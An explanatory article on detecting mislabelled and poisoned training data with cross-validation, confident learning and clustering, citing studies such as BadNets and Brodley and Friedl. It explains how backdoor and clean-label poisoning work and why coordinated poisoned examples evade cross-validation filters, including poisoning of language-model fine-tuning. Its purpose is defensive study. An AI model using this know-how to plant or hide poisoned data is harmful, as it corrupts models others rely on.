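# Cross-validation and clustering as ways to find bad training data

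## What makes a search for bad training data global?

Faults in training data can become faults in the model. A search for these faults is global if it judges each example by its relation to the whole dataset. A pointwise check, such as a keyword filter or a person reading a single item, examines one example at a time. Cross-validation and clustering are both global methods. Cross-validation tests each example against models trained on the others, while clustering groups similar examples so that developers can look for groups that do not belong. Both can find honest mistakes and deliberate sabotage, though not equally well.

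### How training turns examples into behaviour

In supervised learning, a training example consists of features and a label. The features are the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a film review. The label is the answer the model should give, such as "stop sign" or "positive". For a language model, an example can be a question with the desired reply, or a stretch of text in which the next word serves as the label. Google's introductory course *Supervised Learning* describes the model as a large collection of numbers that relate features to labels.

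Training adjusts those numbers. The model produces a prediction for an example, the training program compares the prediction with the label, and the difference between them is the loss, as Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines it. The program then changes the numbers a little so that the loss falls, and repeats this over many batches of examples. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the goal as

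$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\Theta}(x_i), z_i\right)$$

Here $F_{\Theta}$ is the model with parameters $\Theta$, $x_i$ is the input of example $i$, $z_i$ is its label, $S$ is the number of examples and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so in practice developers use an approximate one.

The loss formula has no term for whether a label is true. If most photographs of red octagons are labeled "stop sign", linking red octagons to "stop sign" lowers the loss, so the model learns that link. If photographs with a small yellow square are always labeled "speed limit", linking the square to "speed limit" also lowers the loss. The developer intended only the first link, but the model learns both in the same way. Training also adds up losses across examples, so a hundred examples that agree with one another generally affect the model more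 than one example does.

To compare examples, a global method needs a measure of similarity. Comparing raw pixels works poorly, because two photographs of the same sign from different angles may have hardly a pixel in common. Neural networks provide a better basis for comparison. A network computes in layers, each of which uses learned weights to turn one list of numbers into another and passes the result to the next layer. The list that a late layer produces for an example can serve as its representation. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on data poisoning, divides a model into a feature extractor, which maps an input to its representation, and a classifier, which picks a label from that representation. In a well-trained model, the representations of the two photographs should be close together, and a program can measure the distance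 between them. However, the model supplying the representations may itself have learned from the bad examples.

### Four kinds of bad example

The most ordinary kind of bad training data is the accidentally mislabelled example, and it is common. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. The rate ran from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of some 50 million sketches. In ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 photographs, human reviewers confirmed 2,916 errors, or nearly 6%. Most of these figures concern test data, which researchers often assume to be correct; errors in ImageNet's training labels were already well known. Someone who knows the subject can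 catch many such mistakes by looking at the item and its label. Others are hard to settle even then. For some of the suspect items, no answer won a majority among the study's five reviewers.

An example can also be bad because of its content, even if its label is accurate or it has no label. Microsoft designed its chatbot Tay to learn language from conversations with users, and Tay learned to produce offensive statements. Cinà and colleagues count this among real cases of poisoning and mention a Chinese and a Korean chatbot that developed the same problem. Pointwise checks work best on this kind of bad data, because a filter or a reader can often recognise an insult without knowing anything about the rest of the dataset.

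The remaining two kinds are poisoned examples, which an adversary inserts or alters to change what the model learns. Some adversaries want to lower the model's overall accuracy. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this availability poisoning, because it can make a system useless to everybody, and dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Two years later, Nelson and colleagues showed that a spam filter would begin to block legitimate mail after training on spam that contained many words from ordinary correspondence. A reviewer reading one of those messages would have seen correctly labeled spam. Other availability attacks rely on wrong labels, which a reviewer can see but may well mistake for accidents. The damage is usually easier to notice than the examples that cause it, because standard performance measures fall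 sharply, as NIST points out. A developer can tell from the drop that something is wrong with the data, but not where.

Poisoning for a targeted error or a backdoor gives no such warning. A targeted attack is meant to make the model get a few chosen inputs wrong. A backdoor changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Gu and colleagues trained a classifier of US traffic signs that classified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they bore a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. Its accuracy on photographs without the trigger fell by less than 1%, so a developer who tested the model in the normal way would have found nothing wrong.

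The poisoned photographs in that experiment had wrong labels, so an attentive reader could have spotted any one of them. Clean-label poisons have labels that look correct to a human, so a reader can't use the labels to spot them. This kind of attack is realistic in fields where outsiders supply the data and someone else labels it. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where an attacker can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform and anti-virus software assigns the labels. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples to work, so a method that compares examples with one another has more of them to find.

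### One photograph and ninety-nine others

Suppose a developer has collected 50,000 photographs of traffic signs. One shows a stop sign with a small yellow square near its lower edge but is labeled "speed limit". A reviewer sees nothing odd in the image, because real street signs pick up stickers. The reviewer may notice that the label is wrong, and will probably blame a careless annotator. That guess is sensible, because at ImageNet's error rate a collection of this size would contain about 3,000 labels that are wrong by accident.

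Now suppose that 99 other photographs have the same yellow square and the same wrong label. The planted examples make up only about one in thirty of all the wrong labels, and a reviewer who looks at 500 photographs at random will see one of them on average. Correcting that one leaves the other 99 in the dataset. The evidence of an attack is that the same square appears on a hundred photographs, all labeled "speed limit", and a reviewer can't discover this pattern by studying a single photograph.

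In this case, a developer can learn that yellow squares matter only by comparing the photographs. Once the developer knows this, a pointwise rule that rejects any image with a yellow square would work.

Researchers who study anomaly detection, the search for unusual data, call this a group anomaly. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (Pang, Shen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a set of data points that is abnormal as a whole even though its individual members may not be. Its example is a ring of fake accounts on a social network. Each account can look as normal as a real one, but the links among them are exceptionally dense. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) includes both clusters and series of related points as group anomalies. Most of the detection methods that Pang and colleagues reviewed were built for single anomalous points, and they warn that such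 methods do not carry over to groups.

The same weakness affects companies that let customers train a language model further on their own data. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) found in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* that defences of these fine-tuning services have basic limits if they inspect samples only one at a time.

### Failed predictions and strange groups

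NIST observes that poisoned examples typically differ from those an adversary did not touch, and methods for removing poisoned examples from a training set rely on this. The examples can differ in at least two ways, and cross-validation and clustering each look for a different one.

In cross-validation, the developer trains a model on the other data and flags an example as bad if the model's predicted label differs from the recorded one. If an annotator has labelled a stop sign "speed limit", a model trained on thousands of correctly labelled stop signs will most likely predict "stop sign", and the mismatch exposes the error. Cretu and colleagues, whom NIST credits with the first cleaning procedure for unlabelled datasets, applied a related idea to network traffic. They trained several models on different subsets of the data and combined the models' votes.

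In clustering, a bad example is one that belongs to a group unlike the rest. The developer computes a representation of every example, groups the ones that are close together, and looks for a group that is out of place, such as a tight cluster of images in the class "speed limit" that is separate from the other images in that class. The developer doesn't need to know in advance what the members of the group have in common.

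These two tests can give opposite results. The annotator's lone mistake belongs to no group, so clustering may miss it. The hundred photographs with the yellow square do form a group, but a model trained on 99 of them may learn to associate the square with "speed limit". It would then predict the label of the hundredth, and cross-validation would not flag that photograph. Adding members to a coordinated group may make the group easier to find by clustering but each member harder to find by cross-validation.

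Both methods also use the bulk of the dataset as their standard of what is normal, so they can flag good data that is unusual. For example, Northcutt and colleagues' algorithm flagged a photograph taken from inside an aeroplane, looking out over the runway with part of the nose in sight. The label, "airplane", was right, but the photograph was an unusual picture of one.

### Measuring how well a filter works

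Four numbers describe how well a filter works. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, 50 of them bad, and a filter removes 60 examples.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad examples | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good examples | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of bad examples that the filter removes, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of good examples that it removes, here 20 out of 950, or about 2%. Precision is the share of removed examples that were bad, here 40 out of 60, or about 67%. The 20 mistakes are only about 2% of the good examples but a third of the removals, and the difference between these shares grows when bad examples are rarer.

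A developer can usually trade one measure for another by moving the filter's threshold. If a harsher setting removed 150 examples, including all 50 bad ones, recall would rise to 100%, precision would fall to 33%, and the false positive rate would rise to between 10% and 11%. Google advises favouring recall when a missed case does more harm than a false alarm. A backdoor in an important system seems to fit that description. But false alarms tend to fall on legitimate, unusual examples like the view from the cockpit, and the Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection* warns that losing these makes the training data poorer and less diverse.

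Recall is also the hardest of the three to measure outside an experiment, because researchers know how many bad examples there are only if they planted them. Northcutt and colleagues found that 51% of the items their algorithm flagged were real errors, which measures its precision. People checked only flagged items, so the number of missed errors is unknown and the reported 3.3% error rate is a lower bound.

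The fourth number, the attack success rate, describes the trained model and applies only when there is an attacker. It is the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Suppose the 50 bad examples were stop signs with yellow squares, and the developer trains a model on the 940 examples that the filter kept. If the model then labels 150 of 200 new photographs of stop signs with yellow squares as "speed limit", the attack success rate is 75%, even though the filter removed four-fifths of the bad examples. The ten that survived could also have had no effect, so the developer cannot work out the attack success rate from recall alone and has to train and test the model.

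## How does cross-validation find mislabelled examples?

Cross-validation tests each label with a model that has never seen it.

### The procedure

The developer shuffles the dataset and divides it into *k* equal parts, called folds. With *k* = 5, a collection of 50,000 photographs gives five folds of 10,000. The developer trains a model on four of the folds and uses it to predict the labels of the photographs in the fifth, then repeats this with a new model for each of the other folds. After five rounds, every photograph has one out-of-sample prediction, from the only model that did not train on it. The developer compares this prediction with the recorded label and flags the photograph if they differ.

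In symbols, the rule flags example $i$ when

$$F_{\Theta_{-f(i)}}(x_i) \neq z_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the input, $z_i$ is the recorded label, $f(i)$ is the fold that contains the example, and $\Theta_{-f(i)}$ are the parameters the model learned from the other folds. Using more folds gives each model more training data but takes more compute. Four folds require four training runs, each on 75% of the data, while ten folds require ten runs, each on 90%.

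### Why a model can't check its own training data

Training one model on all the data and comparing its predictions with the recorded labels can miss mislabelled examples, although it takes less computation than cross-validation. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar item in its training data. If the item being checked is in the training data, the most similar item is the item itself, so the classifier returns the recorded label whether it is right or wrong, and the comparison flags no errors.

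Large neural networks can fail in a similar way, because they have enough parameters to memorise individual examples. Müller and Markert (2019) warn in *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets* that a classifier that overfits its data memorises the labels, so the errors no longer stand out. Their tool scores the data it was trained on, but they try to prevent memorisation by switching off random parts of the network during training and stopping training early. Cross-validation doesn't need these precautions to stop a model from memorising the label being tested, because that label isn't in the model's training data.

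### Single, majority and consensus filters

In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, Brodley and Friedl (1999) describe their version of the method, which they developed while classifying land cover from satellite measurements. Their labels came from three existing world maps, which agreed on only about 20% of the Earth's land surface. Brodley and Friedl borrowed the idea from regression analysis, where a statistician can test a suspicious data point against a model fitted to the other points.

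They used three learning algorithms: a nearest-neighbour classifier; a decision tree, which classifies examples by a series of tests on their features; and a linear machine, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. From these they built three kinds of filter. A single-algorithm filter removes an example if one algorithm, trained without that example, predicts a label different from the recorded one. A majority filter removes it if at least two of the three predictions differ from the recorded label, and a consensus filter only if all three do.

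The land-cover data covered 3,398 locations. Brodley and Friedl added four more datasets in which they expected labelling mistakes: 690 credit card applications, 2,310 patches of outdoor scenes, 2,056 patches of country roads, and 3,833 days in south-east Australia graded by the severity of bush fires. They changed some of the training labels themselves so that they could count the errors. They asked experts which classes people tend to confuse, such as grassland and wooded grassland, and swapped labels only between those classes, with a probability of up to 40%. They filtered the training data using four-fold cross-validation, trained a final classifier on what remained, and tested it on a separate tenth of the data, whose labels they had not changed. They repeated this ten times.

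The table gives the average accuracy of the nearest-neighbour classifier on the land-cover data. The share of changed labels stays below 40% because only some classes could be confused.

| Labels changed | No filter | Single | Majority | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.0% | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| 6.8% | 81.8% | 86.1% | 86.6% | 86.1% |
| 14.2% | 76.5% | 82.4% | 85.0% | 82.8% |
| 21.7% | 71.9% | 77.6% | 80.2% | 77.8% |
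| 29.4% | 67.3% | 72.5% | 75.0% | 72.9% |

Filtering made almost no difference when the researchers had added no errors. With 14.2% of the labels changed, the unfiltered classifier's accuracy fell by almost 11 points, and the majority filter restored 8.5 of them. The gains were larger on the road data. With 36.5% of those labels changed, a decision tree reached 66.2% accuracy without filtering and 78.3% with a majority filter, close to the 80.0% it had reached before the researchers changed any labels.

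Filters can handle only so many wrong labels, because they learn from those labels too. In the credit data, which has only two classes, a linear machine trained with 43.9% of the labels wrong scored 72.6% without filtering and 70.7% after a consensus filter. Brodley and Friedl attribute the drop to there being too little good data left to build an accurate filter.

### Discarding good data or keeping bad data

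A consensus filter discards fewer good examples than a majority filter but keeps more bad ones. Suppose each of the three algorithms wrongly rejects 20% of the good examples and wrongly accepts 20% of the bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. A majority filter then discards $3(0.2)^2(0.8) + (0.2)^3 = 10.4\%$ of the good examples and keeps 10.4% of the bad ones. A consensus filter discards $(0.2)^3 = 0.8\%$ of the good examples but keeps $1 - (0.8)^3 = 48.8\%$ of the bad ones, because it keeps an example if even one algorithm reproduces the wrong label.

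The land-cover results show the same trade. The figures below follow from Brodley and Friedl's counts of changed and discarded examples.

| Labels changed | Filter | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | Majority | 95% | 16% | 18% |
| 3.5% | Consensus | 86% | 6% | 35% |
| 14.2% | Majority | 82% | 20% | 40% |
| 14.2% | Consensus | 58% | 7% | 57% |
| 29.4% | Majority | 63% | 29% | 48% |
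| 29.4% | Consensus | 34% | 10% | 58% |

When errors were rare, more than four-fifths of the examples the majority filter removed were counted as correctly labelled. The true share may be lower, because the researchers treated every label they had not changed as correct, and some of the original labels were probably wrong.

The algorithms' mistakes were also far from independent, so adding more algorithms helps less than the formula suggests. With 3.5% of the labels changed, the nearest-neighbour filter alone rejected 18% of the good examples. Three independent filters with that rate would all reject the same good example about 0.6% of the time, but the consensus filter rejected 6% of the good examples, so the algorithms must have tended to fail on the same ones.

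Brodley and Friedl recommend consensus filters when data is scarce and majority filters when it is plentiful. They find that majority filters led to better final classifiers on average, and conclude that keeping bad data did more harm in these datasets than discarding good data.

### Confident learning

The filters described so far use only the class that the model ranks highest. Most models also give a probability for each class, and these probabilities are often skewed. A model trained on many more stop signs than speed-limit signs may give "stop" a high probability for almost every image. Comparing the probabilities directly would then flag many correctly labelled speed-limit signs.

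Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, correct for this by giving each class its own threshold. They released the method as an open-source Python package called cleanlab. It needs only the recorded labels and the out-of-sample probabilities, which they usually computed with four folds, so it works with any model that produces probabilities. The threshold for class $j$ is

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|} \sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}_j(x)$$

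where $X_j$ is the set of examples labelled $j$ and $\hat{p}_j(x)$ is the out-of-sample probability that $x$ belongs to class $j$. In words, the threshold is the average probability that the model gives to class $j$ among the examples that carry that label. An example probably belongs to class $j$ if its probability for $j$ is at least $t_j$. If it passes more than one threshold, the method picks the class with the highest probability. If it passes none, the method leaves it out of the count.

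Take ten photographs, six labelled "stop" and four labelled "speed limit".

| Photograph | Recorded label | Probability of "stop" | Probability of "speed limit" | Probable true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stop | 0.98 | 0.02 | stop |
| B | stop | 0.95 | 0.05 | stop |
| C | stop | 0.95 | 0.05 | stop |
| D | stop | 0.90 | 0.10 | stop |
| E | stop | 0.70 | 0.30 | undecided |
| F | stop | 0.32 | 0.68 | speed limit |
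| G | speed limit | 0.40 | 0.60 | speed limit |
| H | speed limit | 0.45 | 0.55 | speed limit |
| I | speed limit | 0.55 | 0.45 | speed limit |
| J | speed limit | 0.90 | 0.10 | stop |

The threshold for "stop" is the average of the first six probabilities in the "stop" column, which is 0.80. The threshold for "speed limit" is the average of 0.60, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.10, which is 0.425. For photograph I, the model gives "stop" the higher probability, so a plain comparison would flag the photograph. But 0.55 is below the threshold for "stop" and 0.45 is above the threshold for "speed limit", so confident learning accepts the label.

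The method then counts the photographs in a matrix of recorded labels against probable true ones:

| | Probably "stop" | Probably "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "stop" | 4 | 1 |
| Labelled "speed limit" | 1 | 3 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, holds the labels that seem correct. The default pruning rule removes everything off the diagonal, here F and J. A small error in the probabilities would not change which examples are removed. For example, J's probability of "stop" could fall from 0.90 to 0.80 and the photograph would still pass the threshold.

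Another rule uses the matrix to estimate how many labels are wrong in each class, then removes that many examples from the class, starting with those whose recorded label has the lowest probability. To make up for undecided photographs like E, it scales each row up to the number of photographs with that label. The "stop" row becomes 4.8 and 1.2, and the other row stays at 1 and 3, so the estimate is 1.2 + 1 = 2.2 wrong labels out of ten. After rounding, this rule also removes F and J.

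Northcutt and colleagues report that the method produced more accurate models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, than seven competing ways of learning from noisy labels. In ImageNet, they estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were labelled "projectile", a broader class. Removing suspected errors before training moderately improved accuracy on ImageNet.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller also used confident learning to flag suspicious items in ten test sets. Reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged items, so a developer who deleted them all without checking would lose about one good or disputed example for each bad one.

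### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Northcutt and colleagues prove that confident learning finds all the wrong labels, and flags no correct ones, if three conditions hold. Items that truly belong to a class must be more likely to receive its label than items of any other class are. No item may pass the thresholds for more than one class. Errors in the model's predicted probabilities must not move any of those probabilities across a threshold.

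The proof also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true class. Annotators may confuse leopards with jaguars more often than with bathtubs, but every leopard must have the same chance of being labelled a jaguar. Real mistakes often violate this assumption. Müller and Markert give the example of people who mistake big yellowish cats for lions but label black ones correctly.

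Suppose annotators labelled most photographs of stop signs at dusk "speed limit". However the developer splits the data, the training folds contain the same mistake, so the models learn to predict "speed limit" for stop signs at dusk. These predictions match the wrong labels, so the mislabelled photographs are counted on the diagonal of the matrix and the filter keeps them. The few that are labelled correctly may be counted off the diagonal, and the filter would then remove them.

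Accuracy on held-out folds does not reveal systematic labelling errors. Brodley and Friedl point out that if one process labelled all the data, the held-out folds contain the same systematic errors as the rest. High accuracy can then mean that the model has learned the errors. An adversary can create such errors on purpose, but tired annotators and ambiguous instructions can also produce them.

### Hard examples and wrong labels

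A prediction can differ from a label because the label is wrong or because the model is wrong. The main objection to filtering by cross-validation is that it treats both cases alike. A model is most likely to be wrong about unusual examples, small classes and categories that look similar. In the road data, only nine patches belonged to the class "dirt", and four-fold cross-validation leaves the model about seven of them to learn from in each round.

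Müller and Markert measured how similar classes affect the detection of wrong labels. They gave wrong labels to 3% of the images in CIFAR-100, a set with 100 classes, and checked the 1% of images that their tool ranked as most suspicious. When any class could replace any other, 94% of these images had a changed label. When labels changed only within groups of related classes, the figure fell to 43%. On records of credit card default, it was 18%, probably because the features don't predict default well. Their tool doesn't use folds, so these figures may not apply exactly to cross-validation, but a cross-validated model also has trouble with similar classes.

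The result was more extreme on the bush-fire data, where all three filters flagged almost every fire day even before Brodley and Friedl had changed any labels. The majority filter cut the number of fire days in the training set from 972 to about 49, yet the decision tree's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 70.6%. Roughly 70% of all days had no fire, so a classifier that always predicts "no fire" would score about as well. Such a classifier would be useless for predicting fires, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have called the filtering a success. Brodley and Friedl suspect that either the weather measurements were too poor to separate the grades of fire or the grading was too subjective.

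Smith and Martinez (2013), in *An Extensive Evaluation of Filtering Misclassified Instances in Supervised Classification Tasks*, tested filtering with nine learning algorithms on 54 datasets that contained only their natural errors. Filtering with the same algorithm that would later learn from the data did not significantly help any of the nine, and it significantly hurt four. The average accuracy of naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, fell from 76.9% to 75.9%, and that of locally weighted learning fell from 72.8% to 70.9%. Nobody knew which labels in these datasets were wrong, so the study can't show directly that the filters removed good examples, but the falls in accuracy are what one would expect if they had.

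Combining all nine algorithms into one filter worked better, raising the average accuracy of every algorithm (to 78.9% for naive Bayes). These figures are somewhat inflated, because Smith and Martinez tried three settings for how many algorithms had to misclassify an example and reported the best one for each dataset. Letting the nine algorithms vote on the final prediction, without filtering, was more accurate still, at 84.4%. Filtering the data before the vote lowered this to 83.6%, even at the best setting.

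The single-algorithm and nine-algorithm filters behind these results were trained on the whole training set, including the examples they then checked. Smith and Martinez had also tried filtering with two to five folds, but this led to lower accuracy, often significantly lower, which seems to contradict the case for folds. A likely explanation is that a model seldom misclassifies an example it has trained on, so a filter trained on the whole set removes very little. It will miss many errors, but it also does little damage when most labels are right.

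Brodley and Friedl's results suggest that filtering is worth doing when many labels are wrong. On the land-cover data without added errors, a vote of their three algorithms trained on unfiltered data was 87.3% accurate, and a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on data filtered by majority vote was 87.2% accurate. With 14.2% of the labels changed, the vote was 80.1% accurate and the nearest-neighbour classifier was 85.0% accurate.

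The error rate is rarely known in advance, though, and knowing it may not be enough to predict whether filtering will help. Smith and Martinez looked for properties of a dataset that would predict this and found no reliable rule. They estimated the error rate by counting examples that more than 90% of their algorithms misclassified, but this method again can't distinguish wrong labels from hard examples.

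People and algorithms may also disagree about which items are suspect. *Confident Learning* treats a low probability for the recorded label as a sign of error, whereas people judge by what they see in the picture. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the two on CIFAR-10 and found that the errors confident learning flagged did not match those people recognised.

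### Cleaning human preference data

Developers of language models face a version of this problem when they train on human preferences. An annotator reads two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one, and that choice is the label. Annotators disagree and make mistakes, so many of these labels are unreliable. Developers often use the labels to train a reward model, which should give the preferred reply a higher score.

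Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning such data on four public datasets. They call the benchmark PrefCleanBench. None of the 13 methods is k-fold filtering. The closest one trains eight reward models on the dataset and computes, for each pair of replies, the average gap

$$r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the chosen reply and $y_r$ is the rejected one. The method treats the pairs with the smallest gaps as mislabelled. All eight models trained on the pairs they score, so they may have memorised some of the errors. Another method uses a committee of six publicly available reward models, which did not have to learn from the dataset under test. The committee can reject a pair by majority or only when all six models prefer the rejected reply, much like Brodley and Friedl's filters. This avoids the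 cost of folds, although public reward models may have seen such well-known datasets before.

To test each method, Yeh and Li trained a small open language model, Llama3-8B, on the cleaned data and on the original data. A separate reward model then scored the replies. The table shows the average scores for methods that removed the suspicious pairs.

| | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
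|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Reward gap | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Committee, majority | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee, all six | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |

The majority committee beat no cleaning on all four datasets. The reward-gap method made smaller gains on three datasets but lowered the score on UltraFeedback, whether it removed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the pairs. Requiring all six models to agree did worse than no cleaning on three datasets. This is odd, because a stricter rule removes fewer pairs and leaves the data closer to the original. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the unanimous rule's score of 3.27 is far below both the uncleaned result and the majority result, so some of the differences in the table may come from chance in training.

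Removing suspicious pairs generally worked better than swapping the two replies' labels. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 pairs from HelpSteer2 that the majority committee had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Swapping the labels can't fix these prompts, and some of the flagged labels were already right. In other datasets, both replies may be harmful, and then neither label is good to learn from.

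Yeh and Li could not measure any method's recall or false positive rate because there is no agreed answer to which reply is better. They suggest building a benchmark in which people have verified some of the labels, so that researchers can count the errors each method finds and the good pairs it throws away.

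## Does cross-validation still work when bad examples support one another?

Cross-validation can miss errors that follow a pattern, and an adversary can create such a pattern by planting many examples with the same error.

### A hundred poisoned examples in five folds

Suppose a developer has 10,000 photographs of traffic signs, and 100 of them show a stop sign with a yellow square but are labeled "speed limit". With five folds, each fold contains about 20 of these, so each model trains on about 80 of them among its 8,000 photographs. If each model learns to link yellow squares to "speed limit", it will predict that label for the 20 or so in the fold it didn't train on. The predictions will match the labels, so the filter will keep all 100.

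Depending on the images, 80 examples in 8,000, or 1%, may or may not be enough to teach the false rule. Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, planted backdoors in 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, using eight pairs of classes. For each pair, they put a small pattern on some pictures of one class, such as horses, and relabelled them as the other, such as deer. Without a defence, the attack success rate ranged from 11% to 88% and was above 80% for five of the eight pairs. But 1% of CIFAR-10's training set is 500 images, so 80 examples might have a weaker effect even when they are also 1% of the data.

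The model that checks a poisoned example treats it like any other input with the trigger, so the share of poisoned examples that the filter keeps should be close to the attack success rate of the models trained on the folds. Cross-validation would therefore work best against attacks that rarely succeed. At a success rate of 11%, the filter would flag about 89 of the 100 poisoned examples, but at 88% it would flag only about 12.

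Now suppose that the 100 wrong labels are unrelated accidents. Each model still trains on about 80 of them, but they share no feature that it could learn to link to a wrong label. Models that classify 93% of photographs correctly would contradict at least 93 or so of the 100 wrong labels. They would also contradict about 690 of the 9,900 correct ones, but a reviewer could identify those.

Using more folds makes the problem slightly worse, because the model tested on each poisoned photograph has then trained on more of the other poisoned ones. It has trained on about 90 of the other 99 with ten folds, and on all 99 with 10,000 folds of one photograph each.

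### Smaller training sets

The developer can keep poisoned examples out of a model's training data by using less of the data. Instead of training each model on everything outside one part, the developer trains it on one part alone and makes the parts small. If the 100 poisoned examples fall at random among $k$ parts, the chance that a given part contains none of them is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^{100}$$

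| Parts | Examples in each | Poisoned examples in each, on average | Chance of no poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 20 | almost 0% |
| 50 | 200 | 2 | 13% |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 500 | 20 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 90% |

With 500 parts, about 410 contain no poisoned examples, so most of the models are not trained on the false rule. But each model is trained on only 20 photographs. If the set had 43 kinds of traffic sign, like the German benchmark GTSRB, each model would have no examples of more than half of them, so when it disagreed with a label, the model would probably be wrong.

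Clean parts become a majority when the data is split into about 145 parts of 69 examples each. Splitting therefore helps against these 100 poisoned examples only if a model can learn something useful about the task from roughly 70 photographs.

### The lethal dose conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that the more clean examples an accurate prediction requires, the fewer poisoned ones any defence can tolerate. Suppose $n$ clean examples are enough. A developer with $N$ examples can split them into $N/n$ parts, train a model on each, and take a majority vote. Each poisoned example can affect only one part, so if the clean models are reliable, the vote can survive almost $N/(2n)$ poisoned examples. The conjecture is that no defence can do much better. If even the most efficient learning method needs at least $n$ clean examples, any defence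 can tolerate at most $\Theta(N/n)$ poisoned ones, meaning a number proportional to $N/n$, with a constant that the conjecture does not fix. For a dataset of 10,000 examples, the limit would be on the order of 100 poisoned examples if $n$ is 100, and on the order of 10 if $n$ is 1,000.

The formal version concerns a single input $x_0$ whose most likely label is $y_0$. Here $n$ is the smallest number of clean examples from which some learning method predicts $y_0$ with at least a fixed probability $\tau$. The conjecture states that for every learning method there is an attack on a dataset of size $N$ after which

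$$\Pr[\text{prediction} = y_0] \leq \frac{1}{|Y|}$$

where $|Y|$ is the number of classes. The model then does no better on this input than a random guess. On average, the attack inserts and removes no more than $\Theta(1/n) \cdot N$ examples. The adversary knows the distribution of the clean data and can delete examples as well as add them, which is probably more than most outsiders who contribute data can do.

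The main argument for the conjecture compares two possible worlds, $U$ and $V$, in which the correct label for $x_0$ differs. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between them, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Wang and colleagues prove that a learner needs at least $\tau/\delta$ clean examples to tell the two worlds apart, where $\tau$ now measures how reliably it must do so. They also prove that an adversary can make a dataset from $U$ look exactly like one from $V$ by changing $\delta N$ examples on average. If $\delta$ is 0.01 and $\tau$ is 0.5, the learner needs at least 50 clean examples, and the adversary changes 1% of the data on average. Comparing the examples with one another can't expose this attack, because the altered dataset looks like an ordinary dataset from $V$. The developer would need outside evidence about which world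 is real.

Wang and colleagues proved the full conjecture only for some simple tasks. In one, each of $k$ classes has a single possible input, and the learner must discover which label belongs to which input. The learner needs on the order of $k$ clean examples, and poisoning about $1/k$ of the data defeats any defence. They also proved the conjecture for a task in which the learner must memorise every input separately, and for one in which each class forms a round cloud of points around its own centre.

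The conjecture may overstate the danger to a model's overall accuracy. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that different test inputs may require different poisoned examples. An adversary who can spoil any one prediction with 100 examples may not be able to spoil thousands of predictions with the same 100.

### Measuring the harm that each example does

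A developer could also measure whether training on an example makes the model worse, regardless of whether its label looks plausible. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, call this defence Reject On Negative Impact. They tested it on SpamBayes, a filter that learns how strongly each word indicates spam. They wanted to stop their own "dictionary attack", which uses spam full of ordinary words. When these messages made up 1% of the training data, the most effective realistic version of the attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

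To test a message $Q$, they draw 20 training messages $T$ and 50 validation messages $V$ from the existing mail. They train the filter once on $T$ and once on $T$ with $Q$ added, and count the errors on $V$ each time. They repeat this with five random draws and average the difference:

$$\text{impact}(Q) = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \left[e(T_i \cup \{Q\}, V_i) - e(T_i, V_i)\right]$$

Here $e(T, V)$ is the number of errors on $V$ after training on $T$. The small training set makes the effect of $Q$ easier to see, since $Q$ is one message in 21 instead of one in thousands. If $Q$ adds too many errors, the developer leaves it out of the training data.

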